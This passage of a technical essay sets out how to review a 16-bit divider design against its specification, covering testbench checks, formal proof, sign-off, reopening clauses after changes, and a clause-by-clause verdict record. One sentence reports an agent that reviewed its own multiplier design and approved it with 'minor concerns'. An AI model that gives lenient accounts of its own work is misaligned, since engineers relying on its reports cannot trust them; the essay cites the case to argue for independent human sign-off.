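The reviewer then checks the testbench on mutants and traces its expected values to clauses in the specification before running it on the design. Otherwise, an error in the testbench could cause a failure that leads someone to repair a correct design. The tests come before proof because they are usually ready sooner and remove most of the remaining faulty designs.

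The reviewer next tries to prove the clauses that suit formal proof, such as handshakes, resets, deadlines and steps between states. This takes skilled engineers' time. *AI Meets Formal* (Chen, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026), a talk by engineers from Synopsys, NVIDIA and Google, reports that writing formal code and debugging take up half of a formal engineer's time. A time limit for each clause is also sensible. One property in the talk had no result after 12 hours, but the tool proved it in about two minutes once a model had supplied 26 usable helper assertions. Two other properties stayed unproved even with such help. When a clause stays unproved in this way, the reviewer records how many cycles the tool covered and moves on.

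Careful reading comes last because it takes the most attention, and by then the reviewer can concentrate on the clauses that have no proof. Language models can review these clauses first, but some reject so many correct designs that a person has to confirm each problem they flag. The final timing analysis and netlist tests should use the exact version that the reviewer expects to approve.

### Who signs, and what reopens a clause

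A named person should sign each verdict. Models can supply evidence, but an agent that reviews its own work may repeat its misreading. During the VerCore project, for example, the agent reviewed its multiplier design and approved it with "minor concerns". The specification's author should sign the agreed readings, and an engineer who wrote neither the design nor its tests should sign the verdicts. A small team without a third person can at least have the specification's author review the evidence for the clauses where a mistake would do the most harm.

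A signature applies to particular files. Itoh and Kadomoto save the frozen RTL, settings, logs and decision for each version, along with hashes, which are short codes that change if a file does. With such a record, a reviewer can see what a later change affects:

| What changed | What to reopen |
| --- | --- |
| The RTL | Every clause that depends on the changed logic |
| The specification or an agreed reading | That clause, its tests and its assertions |
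| A test, assertion or assumption | Every verdict that relied on it |
| The synthesis tool or chip process | Synthesis, area, timing and netlist tests |
| Somebody found a counterexample | That clause, and the reason the earlier check missed it |

For instance, repairing the handshake in `div16` changes the logic that sets `valid`, so C3 and C5 need to be checked again. When the checks run automatically, repeating them all is safer than trying to work out which clauses the change could affect.

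The amount of checking should depend on what an error would cost. At level C, the FAA drops the review of the design against its requirements and asks only that the design meet its coding standards. The circular doesn't apply to level D. A team can make a rough version of the same judgement with numbers. An extra check is worth its cost if

$$\text{cost of the check} < (p_0 - p_1)\,L$$

where $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the chances of an undetected violation without and with the check, and *L* is the loss if one gets through. Suppose a proof would lower that chance from 2% to 0.5%. If an error means a \$5 million correction to a manufactured chip, the proof is worth up to \$75,000. On an FPGA prototype that an engineer can fix for \$5,000, it is worth \$75. The probabilities will be guesses, but here the losses differ by a factor of a thousand, so even poor guesses lead to the right decision.

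### A completed record for the divider

The record needs three possible verdicts, which are "complies", "violates" and "not established". Without the third, a clause that nobody checked looks the same as one that passed. Here is the record for `div16`:

| Clause | Method | Evidence | Verdict | Open question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C1: correct quotient and remainder | Equivalence proof against a C model | Holds for every dividend and every non-zero divisor, with no reset during the division | Complies | None |
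| C2: error flag and quotient 0 for a zero divisor | Reading, then a test of 5/0 | The code ties `error` to 0, and the quotient is 65,535 | Violates | What should the remainder be? |
| C3: hold the result until the receiver accepts it | Property check with `ready` free to change | Counterexample: `ready` stays at 0, and `valid` is 1 at edge 17 but 0 at edge 18 | Violates | Should a reset discard a waiting result? |
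| C4: reset acts only on a rising clock edge | Reading, then a test with a reset pulse between edges 8 and 9 | The code contains `or posedge rst`, and the pulse stops the division | Violates | Does the clock run during power-up? If not, a compliant reset can't act then |
| C5: result within 18 cycles | Property check | `valid` is 1 at edge 17 after every start, with no reset during the division | Complies | Does the starting edge count as cycle 1? The result is in time either way |

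The design as a whole violates its specification, because a single violated clause is enough. Answering the open questions would not change any verdict, but whoever repairs the divider needs the answers for C2 and C3. The proofs for C1 and C5 assume that no reset arrives during a division. A reset pulse between clock edges would also stop the result from arriving, but the record lists that fault only once, under C4.

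The record needs separate lines for the port comparison, the trial synthesis and the clock frequency. The verdict on clock frequency is "not established". The specification gives timing in cycles but doesn't state how long a cycle lasts, so nobody can judge whether a 17-bit comparison and subtraction will fit into one.

With only the original testbench result, the reviewer would have much less to enter:

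| Clause | What 1,000 passing pairs support |
| --- | --- |
| C1 | No wrong answer in 1,000 of about 4.3 billion possible pairs |
| C2 | Nothing, in the 98.5% of runs that draw no zero divisor |
| C3 | Nothing, because `ready` was always 1 |
| C4 | Nothing, because `rst` never changed between clock edges during a division |
| C5 | The result arrived in time in every division tested |

The testbench provides some evidence for two clauses but does not establish whether the code meets any clause. The evidence for C5 is nearly enough because the step counter takes 16 steps for any pair of numbers, but the reviewer knows that only from reading the code.
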